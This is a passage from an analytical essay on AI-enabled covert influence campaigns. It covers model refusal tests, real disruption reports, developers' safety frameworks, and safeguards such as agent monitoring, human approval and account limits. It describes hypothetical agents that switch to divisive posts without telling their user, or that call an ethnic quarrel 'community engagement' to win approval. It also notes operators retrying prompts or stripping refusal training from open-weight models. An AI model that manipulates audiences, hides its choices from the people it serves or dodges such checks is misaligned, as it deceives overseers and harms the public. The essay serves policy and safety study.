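The next test used simulated conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But one would expect a lower score if a harmful plan is harder to recognise in pieces.

An operator can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting past Opus 4.7, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 46% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice someone who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that the released models run with further monitoring and standing instructions that reduce the risk.

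In the third test, the models had to plan and run an entire campaign without further human prompting. With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task.

The near-total refusal in the turnout and division scenarios of the Mythos Preview system card is reassuring about users who state their purpose. Both scenarios began with an openly harmful request, so a model could recognise the harm in the first message. The results don't show what a model would do if the user asked only for followers and the model discovered much later that ethnic quarrels attract them.

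Testing this would require giving the agent an innocuous goal. Evaluators could tell it to build an audience for a shop in a simulated world where divisive posts get the most replies. They could then count how often the agent switched to such posts and check whether it told the shopkeeper. They would also need a version in which harmless posts get the most replies, to find out whether the agent responds to the incentive or posts about politics anyway.

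In a study with a related design, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a group without AI, a group with "explicit steering" of the model, or one with "non-explicit steering", and measured their attitudes before and after. The study also measured the model's propensity to manipulate, separately from whether the manipulation worked. Propensity is the more important measure for an agent with an innocent goal, since nobody has told it to manipulate anyone. But changing a participant's attitude is a narrower task than choosing whom to address and which dispute to raise.

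### Ordinary requests from covert operators

OpenAI's disruption reports provide more recent evidence, from real operators. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments. The team asked for short comments and images, in the voices of various Americans, that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It based one request for comic strips on a genuine regional newspaper's reporting on power auction prices.

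ChatGPT produced such material, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. As in the Malaysian case, the refused request targeted a real person. A comic strip about electricity prices has no such target and need not contain anything false, since the deception was about who posted it.

The second group asked for cartoons about tariffs that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. It also generated large batches of comments, some with antisemitic tropes, and OpenAI doesn't mention ChatGPT refusing to write them. When the operators asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor people's posts, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

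People chose the themes in both cases. But an internal report from the first group described repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences, work that an agent could take over.

OpenAI's investigators had much more evidence than the comments themselves. The users wrote in Chinese while asking for comments in American voices, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The posts got little or no response, and OpenAI placed the second campaign in Category One.

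OpenAI had a stake in what it was investigating, because the AI industry depends on the data centres that the posts criticised, and accounts linked to the second group also spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. The company acknowledges that the debate about data centres is legitimate, but a developer that screens political content will sometimes have to judge criticism of its own industry.

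OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows the screening problem even more clearly. It covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation was the first in Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. A classifier that looked only for propaganda would have missed most of this use.

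*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT for some forged leaks and audio scripts. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But people in Latin America wrote much of the material published by its fake research centre, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

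The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors, as many honest freelancers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The requests in that August case may also have looked ordinary, because promoting an institute is normal public relations work.

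OpenAI found that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. They are therefore not examples of an agent choosing the issue, but they show that many requests don't reveal the target even when people have already chosen one.

### Manipulation in the developers' policies

A developer's safety policies help determine how much it tests a model before release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from its main process for tracking severe risks. The company now prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through rules on model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before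 releasing them.

Persuasion might fail the last test because an influence campaign usually works slowly, and other people can answer or expose it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The old framework's top threshold had covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, and he thought a danger that large belonged in the framework.

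OpenAI does have a policy on the risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This was reportedly because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking, so the revision may not affect persuasion.

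The four risks match those in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter is for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It lists personalised targeting as one method, so the definition covers the choice of audience, but it doesn't mention the choice of issue.

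The code also treats a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the ease of removing its guardrails as possible sources of risk. Developers who follow it must test models with tools and software like those users are expected to have. Testing an agent only on its answers to single prompts would not meet this requirement, so the required tests could help detect bad choices late in a task.

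Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through interactions, and severe harm is reasonably likely to result. This definition fits a chatbot that wears down one person's resistance better than it fits an agent that has found the dispute that will divide a town but whose individual posts are unpersuasive.

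Google published version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. A model that reaches the level needs a review before release, and possible safeguards include monitoring, account moderation and user verification. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

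Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the source of the two tiers described earlier. It uses this framework to comply with the California law SB 53 and other regulations (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover other dangers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google includes manipulation in its main voluntary framework. None of these policies has a threshold for choosing a divisive issue.

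### Checking what the agent does

When an operator lets a hosted agent choose the target, the developer may be able to detect the campaign while it is still under way, because the steps that investigators might later find in the agent's logs also pass through the developer's model. The first prompt reveals less than one that names a target, but the agent's later steps may reveal much more.

A developer could check the agent at those steps, and might look more closely when it sorts people by religion or ethnicity, starts writing in the names of invented people, or drops its original subject for a political dispute. In the shop's case, a check on the change of subject could flag the move to immigration even though neither the first prompt nor any single post looked harmful. If the check came before publication, the shopkeeper could still stop the posts.

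Monitoring agents requires a lot of computing. Constantin reports an overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company introduced because of hacking risks. A developer could reduce the overhead by checking only agents with tools that can publish. But operators often use their own software to post, so the developer may have the text without knowing where it appeared.

If developers required a person to approve political targeting, the agent would propose an issue and an audience, then wait for a decision. OpenAI's rules already forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in 13 sensitive areas, including housing, insurance and policing. Political targeting is not on the list, perhaps because the company bans campaigning anyway.

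Approval would do little to stop the consultant in the basic case, who wants the campaign and would click "yes". It would do more to prevent accidents. The shopkeeper would find out that the posts were about immigration before they appeared, and the property company would have to decide whether it wanted to accuse its opponents of prejudice. Approval would also create evidence of what a person knew, which prosecutors lacked in several versions of the consultant's campaign. If the request for approval included the false claim about the register and the evidence against it, the consultant could no longer plead ignorance.

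Approval is a safeguard only if the person reads and understands the request. Someone who receives fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading, and an agent that describes an ethnic quarrel as "community engagement" may get permission for something the person hasn't understood. The request should state in plain words the group, the issue and why the agent chose them.

Limits on account tools seem the most promising measure against covert networks because they don't require anyone to judge the message. A company that supplies an agent with posting tools could restrict the agent to accounts that the customer has shown to be its own. A network of invented residents needs many more accounts than a shop, which needs only one on each platform. An advertising agency could register the accounts it runs for real clients. The limit would apply whether the agent or a person chose the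 issue.

This safeguard would not cover someone who uses a hosted model only to write text or code. The Chinese team in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Businesses with many legitimate accounts ask for similar help, so a developer can't refuse all such requests.

### The cost to lawful campaigns

Ordinary political parties, charities and residents' groups also choose issues, audiences and timing, so any safeguard that treats targeting as suspicious will affect them.

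OpenAI avoids some hard judgements by banning political campaigning, even when it is honest. Small campaigns probably lose most from this, because large parties can afford staff and specialised software. Anthropic's rules allow honest campaigning, and its test counts unnecessary refusals as mistakes, so its safeguards must detect deception that may not appear in the request. A residents' group opposed to a data centre could ask for the same comic strip as the Chinese team, based on the same newspaper article. Refusing both requests would deny the residents help on that subject but barely inconvenience a professional operation that can write its own captions.

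Even an accurate classifier would mostly flag lawful users. Suppose 100,000 customers use a model for political messages and 100 of them work for covert operations. A classifier that catches 90% of the covert users and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 1,998 lawful users and 90 covert ones, a ratio of about 22 to 1. These figures are invented, but covert operators are surely a small minority of political users. Developers could reasonably use such a flag to start an investigation, but not to ban an account automatically.

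Investigations can also be intrusive. To learn why an agent changed its subject, a reviewer may have to read a campaign's plans and notes about voters. A party might reasonably object to a private company reading its strategy before an election, especially when the company has political interests. Checks on false identities would intrude less than checks on opinions, since a party that campaigns under its own name has no need to invent supporters.

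### Models beyond the developer's control

None of these measures constrains someone who runs a modified open-weight model. The licence may forbid deceptive campaigns, but the developer can't see a breach. The user can undo the model's training to refuse. Any classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy works without them, and there is no customer account to ban. The user can also leave out any software that requires human approval.

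The operators in the September 2026 investigation mostly turned the safeguards off. Google acknowledges this weakness in its framework. The European code calls for developers to consider this before a release, but it can't be used to recall a copy that someone has already modified.

Some operators still use hosted models. The two Chinese groups in the June report used an American service to criticise American technology, and OpenAI couldn't determine why. Convenience or quality may have mattered more to them than secrecy. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had described a case in which the strategy instead emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines.

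Stricter safeguards could push more operators in that direction, and investigators would then lose the prompts and account records that exposed the October operations. This risk is a reason to judge a safeguard partly by what operators would do next, because blocking a comic strip may achieve less than quietly investigating who asked for it. It still doesn't justify letting hosted models run covert campaigns.

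Open-weight models can also weaken the case for safeguards elsewhere. When Google assesses the risk of releasing a model, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have fewer protections, since its own release would then probably add little danger. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model could set the standard for all. Google warns that some of its measures will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

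An operator with a modified model still needs social media accounts, which the platforms control. Most of the accounts IntelEye bought for its agents didn't work.
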